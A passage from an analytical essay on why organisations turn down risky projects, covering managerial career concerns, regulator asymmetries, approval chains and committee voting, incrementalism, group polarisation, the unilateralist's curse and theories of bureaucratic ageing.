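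Lovallo, Kahneman and two McKinsey consultants argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2020 that the problem is worst for managers who make few decisions. Shareholders and boards judge a chief executive on the company's overall performance, so successes can make up for failures. But a committee that considers only a few proposals a year may have no successes to point to if it backs risky ones. McKinsey Quarterly describes a mid-level executive at a large manufacturer who decided not to propose an investment with an even chance of losing $2 million or returning $10 million. His superiors would have liked the investment, but because he never proposed it, they could not question his decision.

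A failed project leaves a budget overrun and the name of whoever approved it, but a missed success leaves little trace unless a competitor later makes the same product. Hindsight adds to this imbalance. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes a chief executive who enthusiastically approves a gamble and, after it fails, remembers never having liked it. Thaler advises managers to write down everyone's assumptions beforehand, so that a boss can later tell a bad decision from bad luck. Office workers joked about the problem, saying that nobody was ever fired for buying an IBM computer, even when a cheaper one would have done.

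Caution can arise even if employers never punish failure. Bengt Holmström showed this in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), using a model in which employers can't observe a manager's ability and have to infer it from results. Suppose they think a manager is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that a good manager would succeed at a risky project 70% of the time and a mediocre one 30% of the time. Their estimate of the chance that she is good will rise to 70% if she succeeds and fall to 30% if she fails, but on average it will stay at 50%. If her future pay follows that estimate, the project makes her pay less certain without raising it on average, so a risk-averse manager prefers a safe project that reveals nothing about her ability.

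The same manager might choose differently under other career rules. If employers promote only people they think are at least 60% likely to be good, the risky project is her only chance of promotion. If they instead dismiss anyone they rate below 40%, the project gives her an even chance of losing her job. Career concerns therefore produce caution mainly where managers lose more by looking bad than they gain by looking excellent. That may be truer of a secure post with a pension than of a job in a fast-growing firm with many senior posts to fill.

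The imbalance is especially clear for regulators, who share the blame when they approve something harmful but gain almost nothing from a success. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe limb defects in thousands of babies in other countries, and President Kennedy rightly gave her an award. A reviewer who approves a good drug a year early also saves lives, but nobody can identify the people who were saved. The pressure on the agency changed when people waiting for treatment made themselves visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at its headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, and over the next few years it introduced quicker routes to approval.

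### How cautious managers are

The most quoted figures come from a survey reported in *A bias against investment?* (Koller, Lovallo and Williams, 2011). It asked 1,500 managers to imagine investing $100 million for a possible return of $400 million, and to give the highest chance of losing the whole investment that they would accept. A risk-neutral manager would accept up to 75%, the point at which the expected return equals the $100 million invested. The managers typically accepted 18%, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020). A manager with that limit would refuse a project with a 20% chance of failure, although its expected profit is $220 million. Only 9% of the managers would accept a chance of loss of 40% or more.

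They were just as cautious when the stake was $10 million and the return $40 million. If they had mainly feared for the company's survival, they should have been bolder with the smaller sum. Their caution fits narrow framing or career concerns better.

But the investment was imaginary, and managers may not have believed the stated odds. Someone who has seen many proposals deliver less than they promised may sensibly demand a wide margin. In support of this suspicion, Kahneman and Lovallo also argue that people who are too timid about gambles are too optimistic in their forecasts, because they plan from the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Thaler told Outlook Business about a survey in which people starting new businesses typically put their chance of success at 90%, when the true figure was more like 40 to 50%.

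The two mistakes could cancel out, since a timid manager who overestimates every project's chances might approve about the right number. In the McKinsey example, however, the optimism would have to be enormous, because a typical manager wants at least an 82% chance of success and the project breaks even on average at 25%. A manager as overoptimistic as those founders would still reject profitable projects. For an investment that could only double the company's money, the break-even chance is 50%, and the same optimism could easily lead managers to approve bad projects.

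Bhargava and Hyde (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large North American firms who chose a performance goal and received real money only if they met it. Nearly half chose a goal below the one with the highest expected reward, losing an average of 46% of the potential reward. Ordinary risk preferences couldn't explain this, and neither could pessimism, since the employees overestimated their own productivity. The study shows that people often choose too cautiously at work when the reward is their own, but it doesn't show how they would invest a company's money.

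These studies support premise 3, that large companies turn down too much risky work. But none of them compares old organisations with young ones, so they aren't evidence that the problem gets worse as a company ages.

### When caution is right

Rabin and Bazerman think most corporate risk aversion is a mistake, but they make an exception for risks that could destroy the firm. Elm Wealth (2016) ran a game that shows how badly people can do even when the odds favour them. Players started with $25 and could bet on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at $250. Only 21% reached the cap, though about 95% should have. Many bet too much, and others bet too little or bet on tails.

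Without the cap, a player would have maximised expected winnings by staking everything on every flip, with only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten flips. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the player would bet 20% of their money each time. An organisation that will face many decisions should therefore refuse some gambles that are favourable on average, because losing one would ruin it. It could accept smaller versions of the same gambles, so the need to survive doesn't justify refusing those as well.

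Caution also makes sense when a decision is irreversible and waiting would provide information. Suppose one of Thaler's managers could wait a year and learn for certain how the project would turn out. Investing now is worth $500,000 on average. Waiting, and investing only if the news is good, is worth half of $2 million, or $1 million, minus the cost of the delay. If the delay costs less than $500,000, the manager would be right to say no this year even though the project is favourable. Waiting doesn't help when the only way to find out is to try, as in much research.

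Losses that fall on outsiders are harder to judge by the organisation's own goals. A chemical company might profit on average from a plant that has a small chance of poisoning a town. If the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage, its shareholders keep the full gain and bear only part of the loss. Without regulation, such a company will probably take too much risk, so making it more cautious is part of a regulator's job.

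The economist Arnold Kling argues in *Organizational Evolution* that the upside of a gamble matters more to a new organisation, while an established one has more to lose. He thinks that much of the purpose of bureaucratic rules is to limit risk, and that this is mostly a good thing. His argument is strong for projects that could damage what an organisation already has, such as a bank's reputation for keeping deposits safe, but weak for projects that risk only a fixed sum. A failed $1 million product might bankrupt a company of ten people, while a large publisher could easily absorb the loss and afford to try 22 more. An established organisation should therefore be more careful than a new one with its reputation and bolder with small amounts of money. If it is equally timid about both, Kling's argument justifies only its caution about reputation.

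### Organisations that gamble

Organisations sometimes take more risk when they are doing badly. In 1980 Edward Bowman found that, within most of the industries he studied, companies with higher profits also had steadier ones. This was a puzzle, because investors normally expect higher profits to come with more risk. In 1988 Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas proposed an explanation based on a target, which they took to be the industry's typical return. They found that Bowman's pattern held among companies below the target, while above it higher returns went with more risk. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account of people who gamble to escape a loss. It also fits self-interest, since a manager who will lose the job unless profits recover may have little to lose from a bad bet.

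Volatile profits may reflect poor management as much as deliberate risk-taking. Philip Bromiley tried to avoid this problem in 1991 by measuring risk through disagreement among analysts' earnings forecasts. He found that poor performance led to more risk, which led to still worse performance. Other researchers have argued that a serious threat makes organisations rigid, so that they centralise control and fall back on familiar routines. James March and Zur Shapira suggested that managers take more risk when they focus on reaching a target and less when they focus on approaching bankruptcy.

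An organisation's caution can therefore change within a year or two, even if its rules stay the same. A prosperous old company may look timid beside a struggling start-up mainly because it is prosperous, and the same company may take reckless risks after two bad years. Comparisons between old and young organisations have to allow for how well each is doing.

### Telling excessive caution from sensible caution

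The 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article suggests comparing managers' choices with those the chief executive would make. It estimates that the difference cost one high-performing company 32% of the value of a year's investments, and calls this loss a "risk aversion tax". The estimate comes from a single company and assumes that the chief executive is right. Thaler considers overconfidence the most important bias among managers, and says that overconfident chief executives pay too much when they buy other companies. Some of the 32% could therefore reflect good judgement by the managers.

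A stricter test works without deciding how much risk a company should take. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive with two decisions to make. In the first meeting she turns down a sure $70 million in favour of an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. In the second she rejects a project with an even chance of losing $6 million or gaining $10 million. Together her choices give the company an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $64 million or $80 million, which is better however much anyone dislikes risk. Companies make this mistake when sales staff chase every deal while the legal department avoids every danger.

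Researchers can put explicit values on the two kinds of error a regulator can make. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. They calculated that the best figure was about 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By this reckoning, the problem is applying the same standard to both diseases, since it is far too cautious for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

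Such rules can change. According to McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman was more hopeful about organisations than about individuals because an organisation can adopt procedures that correct its members' biases. One such procedure is reviewing projects in batches, which counts against premise 2 because an extra procedure would lead a company to accept more risky work.

The most direct evidence would come from following up rejected projects, which few organisations do. The venture-capital firm Bessemer publishes a list of famous companies it passed over, including Apple and Google, but the list can't show whether Bessemer was too cautious without a count of the failures it also avoided. A research fund could get better evidence by financing some of its rejected proposals at random. In the earlier example, the lenient board approved 32 proposals that the strict board turned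 down, and four of them succeeded. The strict board could learn whether the 32 were worth the money by funding some of them at random, but ten would be too few, because there is about a 20% chance that none of the ten would succeed.

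## Consensus, required approvals and small steps

An organisation can start turning down more good projects just by requiring more approvals, even if none of its members becomes more timid. Every reviewer makes mistakes, and if each of them can stop a project, one mistaken refusal is enough to end it.

### One yes or every yes

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a proposal passes up through the levels and goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve it alone. A company that requires six sign-offs is a hierarchy in this sense. A market with many investors is closer to a polyarchy, since an entrepreneur can be turned down by nine investors and still get the money from a tenth.

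Suppose *n* reviewers judge independently, and each approves a certain kind of proposal with probability *p*. The chance that all of them approve it is *p*ⁿ. The chance that all of them reject it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If three reviewers each approve 90% of good proposals, 73% of good proposals pass when all three must agree, and 99.9% pass when one approval is enough. The same formulas apply to bad proposals, with a lower *p*. When all reviewers must agree, adding more of them therefore stops more good proposals as well as more bad ones.

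Whether that is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. Suppose a fund receives 100 good proposals and 900 bad ones, and each reviewer passes a good one with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The last three columns give the fund's total gain in millions of pounds for three pairs of payoffs, where "+10, −1" means that a good project gains £10 million and a bad one loses £1 million.

| Who must approve | Good approved | Bad approved | +10, −1 | +30, −1 | +30, −30 |
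|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99.0 | 576.0 | 414 | **2,394** | −14,310 |
| One reviewer | 90.0 | 360.0 | 540 | 2,340 | −8,100 |
| Both of two | 81.0 | 144.0 | 666 | 2,286 | −1,890 |
| All three | 72.9 | 57.6 | **671** | 2,129 | 459 |
| All four | 65.6 | 23.0 | 633 | 1,945 | 1,277 |
| All five | 59.0 | 9.2 | 581 | 1,762 | **1,495** |
| All six | 53.1 | 3.7 | 528 | 1,591 | 1,484 |

With the first payoffs, requiring three approvals gives the best result. The third reviewer wrongly refuses 8.1 good projects, which costs £81 million, but stops 86.4 bad ones, which saves £86.4 million. A fourth would refuse 7.3 more good projects, at a cost of £73 million, and would stop 60% of the few remaining bad ones, saving only £35 million.

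When a success is worth £30 million and a failure costs £1 million, one reviewer does better than any longer chain, and letting either of two reviewers give approval does slightly better than that. When a failure costs as much as a success gains, requiring five approvals works best. The reviewers are equally good in every case, so the number of approvals alone doesn't show whether an organisation requires too many.

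Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived a formula for the best number of levels. Let β be the total loss if the fund approved every bad proposal, divided by the total gain if it approved every good one. If reviewing costs nothing, the best number is

ln(β × ln *p*₂ / ln *p*₁) / ln(*p*₁ / *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that a reviewer passes a good and a bad proposal. For the three pairs of payoffs, β is 0.9, 0.3 and 9, and the formula gives 2.5, 1.2 and 5.4, which fits the table. It also shows that a better pool of proposals calls for fewer levels. If three in ten of the fund's proposals were good instead of one in ten, a single reviewer would beat any longer chain even with the first payoffs.

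Some mistakes about the payoffs cost more than others. A fund that requires five approvals when one would be best loses a quarter of its possible gain, while a fund that requires one when it needs five loses £8.1 billion. If a fund thought the second and third pairs of payoffs equally likely and had to use the same approval chain for both, five approvals would again be best. But it could do much better by sorting its proposals by how much damage failure would cause, as Bezos advised with his one-way and two-way doors.

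The table also leaves out review time. A chain saves work, because later reviewers never see what earlier ones refused. With three levels, the average proposal gets 1.7 reviews, compared with three in a committee of three. But committee members can review a proposal at the same time, while a project that survives the chain has to wait for each level in turn. Sah and Stiglitz note that such delays can destroy a project's value if competitors are working on the same thing, as in a patent race.

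### When reviewers affect each other

Reviewers seldom make independent mistakes. Suppose that on half of the proposals every reviewer reaches the same verdict as the first, perhaps because they all trained in the same place. With the first payoffs, requiring three approvals now gains £606 million. That is only half the improvement over a single reviewer that independent reviewers would have brought. With the third payoffs, no chain of reviewers makes money, because however long it is, at least 180 bad proposals get through and lose more than all the good ones could earn.

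Like-minded reviewers also block fewer good projects, since they tend to pass the same ones. Departments with separate jobs block more. A lawyer and a security engineer look for different faults, so one's approval is little help in predicting the other's decision. If six such departments each pass 90% of good proposals, only about 53% get past all six.

Reviewers may also change their standards when the approval rule changes. Sah and Stiglitz mostly set this possibility aside, but Piezunka and Schilke tested it in ten experiments in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*. They begin with the venture-capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, whose investment committee kept turning down start-ups that later succeeded because too few partners voted for them. When the firm decided that one partner's vote would be enough, the partners became much less willing to vote yes, and the new rule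 didn't have the effect the firm wanted.

In the first experiment, 140 business students in small teams read about nine start-ups and voted on each without discussion. On average, they voted for 2.86 of the nine when one yes was enough for the team to invest, and 3.89 when two were needed. In another experiment, people voted yes more often when a single no would block the investment (5.26 out of nine) than when it took three (4.66). The likely reason is that someone whose lone yes would decide the matter has to imagine that everyone else has said no, and wonder whether the others are right.

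When Piezunka and Schilke pooled data from 50 teams in two of the experiments, the number of investments didn't differ significantly between the rules, though a sample that small could miss a moderate difference. The change in voting was weaker after teams had talked, and it disappeared for start-ups that voters knew more about than their teammates did.

This is a real problem for premise 2, that more approvals lead organisations to reject more risky work. If each reviewer becomes more lenient as the chain gets longer, *p*ⁿ exaggerates the effect of adding a reviewer. But everyone in these teams wanted the same thing, and nobody could lose a job over a vote. A company's lawyers will take the blame if it is sued, so they have little reason to be more lenient just because the security team is also checking.

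### How averages sink a divisive proposal

Many committees give nobody a veto and rank proposals by their average score. Grant panels often do this, although some funders are trying other rules. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals on a ten-point scale. The first gets 7 from everyone. The second gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2, which averages 6.8. If there is money for only one, the first wins, even though three reviewers thought the second was outstanding and none thought that of the first.

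Averaging works well when reviewers are estimating the same thing and differ only by random error, because their errors tend to cancel. It works badly when an exceptional project is worth far more than its score suggests. Suppose a 7 means a project is worth £2 million, a 9 means £20 million, a 10 means £50 million, and a 2 or a 3 means it is worthless. Averaging those values instead of the scores makes the first proposal worth £2 million and the second £24 million.

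*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) models how approval rules affect venture capital investments. In the model, each partner is good at judging a different part of a start-up, such as its team, product or market. If a few start-ups are worth far more than the rest, the best ones usually have one extraordinary strength and are otherwise mediocre, so most partners judge them to be mediocre. A modelled fund with five partners and 25 investments has a 55.7% chance of finding at least one that returns ten times its cost if one enthusiastic partner can approve a deal, compared with 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all must agree.

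Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed the largest American venture-capital firms, and 35 replied. For the earliest investments, 60% let a single "champion" approve a deal whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone used a veto. Only 20% let a champion decide at the next stage, and even fewer did later, when the returns are less extreme. *Catching outliers*, the version of the paper that *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, reports that the firms said they let champions decide in order to catch outliers.

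The survey shows what prominent firms do, but not whether the rule works. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) examined this in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, using the records of an American accelerator, a programme that invests in very young companies and trains their founders. The accelerator chose start-ups by average score. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 that it accepted, but would have rejected if it had ranked them by their highest single score, with 63 that it rejected but would have accepted under that ranking. The 48 were less likely to fail and more likely to raise further money, but there was some evidence that the 63 included more of the very big successes. The accelerator had funded and trained only the 48, which may partly explain why they were less likely to fail.

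Champions can also back a project out of bias or self-interest. Judges working alone gave scores 8–11% higher to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling, and this bias disappeared when the judges interviewed founders together and talked afterwards. Malenko and colleagues warn that a champion rule fails if partners use it to push pet projects. They suggest this may be why large companies rarely seem to use one for research and development, where a manager may gain personally from a project that is bad for the company.

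### Why agreement favours small changes

Suppose a museum closes at 5 pm, and its five trustees would prefer 5.30, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each will vote for a new time only if it is nearer to their ideal than 5 pm. A majority would support 7 pm. If all five have to agree, the museum can't move to 6 pm or later, because the trustee who wants 5.30 would be no better off. If they settle on 5.30, that trustee will then block every further change.

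Long chains of approval also magnify mild preferences. If each manager approves 98% of small changes and 80% of large ones, six managers in a row will approve 89% of the small changes but only 26% of the large ones. In the start-up described at the beginning, updates needed one approval and new products needed six, so these managers would approve 98% of the updates and 26% of the new products. Staff who noticed this would probably stop proposing new products.

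### Lindblom's defence of muddling through

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that incrementalism, or making small changes to existing policy, was usually the best a government could do. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could list every value that matters, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one he would trade for another. He could then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all controls, and choose the best. Lindblom called this the root method, because it starts again from the fundamentals each time. In the alternative, the branch method, the official takes a simple goal such as steady prices, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to repeat the process soon.

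Lindblom's first argument was that nobody can carry out the root method on a complicated problem. It needs more information than anyone has, and people don't know how they would rank values such as employment and stable prices in general. But they can usually say which of two actual policies they prefer, and that choice settles how much of one value to give up for another in that case. The comparison is easier when the options are close to the present policy, because officials already know roughly what that policy does and only have to predict the effects of the differences.

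Lindblom also valued agreement as the practical test of a good policy. People who can't agree on their aims can't test a policy by asking whether it serves those aims, but they may still agree on the policy itself. American liberals supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions. Lindblom thought the root method offered no better test where people disagreed about values.

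Lindblom accepted that the branch method leaves out a great deal, including important consequences and whole groups of people, but he argued that almost every important interest has a watchdog. If one agency neglects farmers, for example, a farmers' lobby or another agency objects and gets the policy changed. *Assessing incrementalism*, an article by Leslie Pal, quotes him as writing that this bargaining can secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any one planner could.

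His last argument was that an official who takes small steps never has to stake everything on one prediction. Each step tests the prediction behind the one before, and if a step goes wrong, the official can correct it fairly quickly.

Small steps need not be slow. In a later article (1979), Lindblom argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large reform. His defence of small steps therefore suits an organisation that can keep taking them, but it applies much less to the museum, where the need for unanimity ends the series after the first step.

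### Where small steps fail

Some projects can't be divided into useful steps. Paul Schulman made this argument against Lindblom in 1975 using the American space programme, since a rocket that gets halfway to the Moon achieves very little. Yehezkel Dror had objected in 1964 that small steps work only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem isn't changing much. A photography company could have improved its film slightly every year and still have missed the move to digital cameras. Lindblom himself had admitted that officials may overlook excellent policies merely because no earlier policy leads to them.

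The watchdog argument is weakest for new things. People who would lose from a change already exist and usually know who they are, but those who would gain from an undiscovered drug have no lobby. The AIDS activists described earlier were an exception, because they knew treatments were on the way.

In *Assessing incrementalism*, Pal also questions whether governments can reverse small steps. A new subsidy creates recipients who will fight to keep it, and a new required approval may create an office whose staff believe the approval is important. If so, small steps towards caution could be harder to undo than Lindblom supposed.

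Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015) finds that Lindblom's case against the root method has grown stronger since 1959, while his alternative, the branch method, has almost disappeared as a complete strategy. Parts of the branch method are thriving in many applied fields, often alongside the sort of calculation that Lindblom thought impractical. For example, a software company might test hundreds of small changes to a web page and let a computer pick the best.

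### Discussion can make a group bolder

Having to reach consensus does not always make a group cautious. According to Eliaz, Ray and Razin, in *Choice Shifts in Groups*, most people who studied groups before 1961 expected them to favour compromise and caution. Then James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, found the opposite in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. He gave people stories in which someone had to choose between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job at a large company for a new firm that might fail. Each participant first gave the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk, and then the group discussed each story until it agreed on a figure. The groups accepted more risk than their members had accepted alone.

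Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem confirmed this in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), using 12 such stories. Members' private opinions also became bolder after the discussion and remained so two to six weeks later. The opinions of people who had no discussion didn't change.

Later work showed that groups can shift towards either caution or risk. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues had people choose between two events, and varied the odds while keeping the expected values constant. Groups were more cautious than individuals when the chances were 60% and 40%, but tended to take more risk when they were 80% and 20%. Stoner himself reported in 1968 that some stories made groups bolder and others more careful, depending on which choice people widely admired.

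Discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already lean, a pattern psychologists now call group polarisation. One explanation is that someone who favours a project for one reason hears two more from colleagues who agree. Another is that people like to be at least as bold, or as prudent, as the rest of the group.

Most of these participants were advising imaginary people and had nothing to lose. If the pattern holds in real organisations, discussion would exaggerate whatever attitude an organisation already had, making enthusiastic founders more enthusiastic and worried hospital lawyers more worried. That counts against premise 2 as a general statement, though discussion could make an already cautious organisation harder to change.

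### When anyone can act alone

Removing required approvals also has dangers. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when several people could each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want the best for everyone, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. If each acts whenever their own estimate is positive, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for all. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have overpaid, since everyone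 else thought the item was worth less.

If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful action good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for a polyarchy. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of an action whose true value is −1, where the errors in people's estimates of that value are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would take the action 16% of the time. With four people able to act, the chance that someone does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

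The curse works in reverse when each person can block an action. If a good project is worth +1 and five people each hold a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly uses it. A majority vote among the five would wrongly block a good project, or wrongly approve a bad one, only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend majority voting as one remedy for both problems, along with respect for existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone.

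They also calculate how much more cautious people should be when they can't consult each other. Suppose that actions are as likely to be good as bad, and that their values typically vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. If two people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. The students in Piezunka and Schilke's experiments changed their votes in this direction without anyone telling them to.

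Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't obviously support their advice, since much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urns described earlier and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from this record that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues counter that successes may be more memorable than failures. They add that the curse could have been useful in the past by offsetting people's excessive deference to authority. If so, it would be more dangerous in science now that scientists win prizes for originality.

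Neither side has counted the cases. The curse matters more when an action could do great and lasting harm to outsiders, as the rabbits did. It is a weak reason to require six signatures for a product whose failure would cost its maker £1 million.

### Reviewers with and without a veto

An organisation can consult more people without giving each of them a veto, so Premise 2 is too simple in implying that more rules and approvals always mean more refusals. Suppose the fund with the first payoffs replaces its three required approvals with a committee of five, any four of whom can approve a proposal. Although it now needs four yes votes instead of three, it approves 92% of good proposals instead of 73%, while the share of bad ones it approves rises only from 6% to 9%. Its gain rises from £671 million to £840 million. The committee needs about 3,300 extra reviews, so the change is worthwhile if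 a review costs less than about £50,000. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that when a committee grows, the number of yes votes it requires should also grow, but by less than the number of new members.

Premise 2 is therefore most plausible where each new reviewer can stop a project alone, looks for a different fault, and has no reason to trust the others to catch mistakes. Sign-offs from separate departments often work this way. The premise is much less plausible where an organisation adds people to a discussion or a majority vote. Even where it holds, the organisation may not be rejecting too many projects. The fund that required three approvals turned down 27 of its 100 good proposals, but with those reviewers and payoffs, requiring any other number of approvals would have left it worse off.

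## Why age itself might make an organisation conservative

A new fund that requires six approvals would reject as many good projects as one that has required six for a century. The arithmetic of approvals therefore can't explain why an organisation would become more cautious over time, so Premise 1, that organisations add rules and approvals as they age, needs its own explanation. Social scientists have offered several since the 1960s, but most depend on size, success or slowing growth rather than age alone. These usually come with age but don't have to.

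### Downs's law and its exception

The economist Anthony Downs proposed a law of increasing conservatism in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). It holds that organisations tend to become more conservative as they get older, unless they grow very rapidly or go through internal upheaval, such as a large turnover of staff. Conservatism here means resistance to change. It overlaps with institutional risk aversion, but it also includes resistance to bad changes, which an organisation can refuse without giving up anything good.

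Downs was mainly interested in what he called bureaus. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964), a short preview of the book, defined a bureau as a large organisation that has mostly full-time staff, hires and promotes people for how well they do their jobs, and doesn't sell most of what it produces. The University of California and the Roman Catholic Church were bureaus by this definition, but General Motors wasn't, because its sales showed what its work was worth. The theory therefore applies more closely to universities than to the software start-up of the standard example.

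According to Downs, a bureau becomes more efficient as it ages, but it also acquires more rules and becomes harder to change, and its officials start to care more about keeping it going than about doing its job well. He thought much of this was rational, because changing the habits of a large organisation is so expensive that its leaders should turn down most suggestions for change. Campbell (2013), in *The Way of Bureaucracy*, found these ideas fascinating but impressionistic, and thought they badly needed testing, perhaps by following organisations over time.

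Downs's law makes an exception for organisations that go through a burst of growth. If growth can stop an organisation from becoming conservative, age can't be the whole cause. Downs explained the law in terms of rules and staff, and growth affects both.

### Rules left over from past cases

When an unusual case first comes up, somebody has to work out how to handle it. Repeating that decision is quicker than making a new one, so the organisation writes it down as a rule. This is partly why old organisations are efficient. But some rules come from mistakes that may never happen again. Crooked Timber's *The inevitability of red tape* (2015) suggests that every big mistake, such as unnoticed embezzlement or a badly handled harassment case, leaves some permanent bureaucracy behind. It casts doubt on the common explanation that administrators create red tape for their own benefit, because senior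 executives could gain a lot by cutting it and many have tried.

The number of mistakes made in an organisation should depend on how many people it has employed and for how long. If the 140-year-old map publisher from the earlier example has always had 12 employees, its staff have done 1,680 years of work in total. If the four-year-old delivery company grew steadily to 8,000 employees, its staff have done about 16,000. At the same rate of mistakes per year of work, the delivery company would already have nearly ten times as many rules.

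The link with age also depends on whether anyone removes rules. Suppose an organisation starts with no rules, then each year adds ten and drops 5% of those it already has. It will have about 80 rules after ten years, 185 after 50 and 199 after 100, and it will never have more than 200. It becomes much more rule-bound in its first few decades, but hardly any more so between its 100th and 200th years.

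Organisations can remove rules quickly when their leaders want to, as Amazon's 375 changes suggest. But anyone who abolishes a check on expenses risks being blamed if someone later embezzles money.

### The people who stay

Downs divided self-interested officials into climbers, who want more power, income and prestige, and conservers, who want to keep what they have. Conservers oppose change because it might leave them with less. Downs expected conservers to become more common when an organisation stops growing, because it then has fewer promotions to attract climbers.

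Suppose an organisation has 100 managers and 900 other staff, and each manager stays for 20 years. If it isn't growing, about five management posts open each year, so the other staff have a 1 in 180 chance of promotion a year. If it is growing by 20% a year, it also needs 20 new managers, and the chance rises to 1 in 36. When growth stops, some climbers will leave for better prospects elsewhere, and others will stay and become a different type of official. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of student notes on the book, lists the chance of promotion as one of the things that decide an official's type, along with temperament and the nature of the post.

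This mechanism explains Downs's exception, since fast growth creates promotions in an organisation of any age. But climbers may not make an organisation bold. Kling, in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, recalls that the US Federal Reserve was full of climbers when he worked there, yet he considers it a fundamentally conserver institution. He thinks climbers are as comfortable with procedure as conservers are, because both accept the system but want different things from it. If so, replacing conservers with climbers would change little unless the organisation also promoted people for taking good risks.

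Kling thinks the people who do push for change are the ones Downs called zealots, who are devoted to one narrow cause. Howard McCurdy, who has written books on the American space programme, argues in *NASA's First 50 Years* that a new agency may attract more than its share of zealots and talented people, but that almost any large organisation ends up with fairly average staff. He surveyed NASA's employees about their beliefs and working practices in 1988, when the agency was 30 years old, and NASA's history division repeated the survey in 2006 with much the same results. That counts against the idea that an organisation's culture grows steadily more rigid, although most of the change could have happened before 1988.

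Organisations also tend to hire in bursts, taking on many young people during a few years of rapid growth and far fewer afterwards. These recruits grow older together, and once they hold the senior posts, they block promotion for everyone below them. Downs called such a group an "age lump". The blockage ends when its members retire at about the same time, and the organisation then has to replace most of its leaders at once.

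Bianchi and Paradisi (2026) describe a similar blockage in the wider labour market. As people live longer and retire later, workers over 50 hold more of the management posts, which slows the careers of younger colleagues. Later retirement can block careers in young firms as well as old ones. Bianchi and Paradisi study careers and pay, and think experienced workers can benefit a firm in the short term. Downs's claim that blocked careers lead to timid decisions is still only a theory.

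### Why inert organisations survive

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, two sociologists, gave a very different explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). It doesn't require anyone to be timid, lazy or selfish. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that are reliable, meaning that they deliver the same quality every time, and accountable, meaning that they can explain how they spent their money and made their decisions.
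2. To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure from one day to the next. It does this with routines and settled roles.
3. Whatever makes a structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change.
4. Organisations that are hard to change therefore survive more often than those that are easy to change.

Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having structural inertia if its core structure changes slowly compared with its surroundings. The core includes the organisation's stated purpose, forms of authority, basic technology and market. A newspaper that redesigns its front page every year still has a lot of inertia if it needs 20 years to adjust to the internet.

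On this account, the qualities that keep an organisation in business also make it hard to change, so inertia isn't a defect. Airline passengers would rather have a flight that leaves on time every day than one that is occasionally excellent, and an airline that gives them this will be hard to reorganise.

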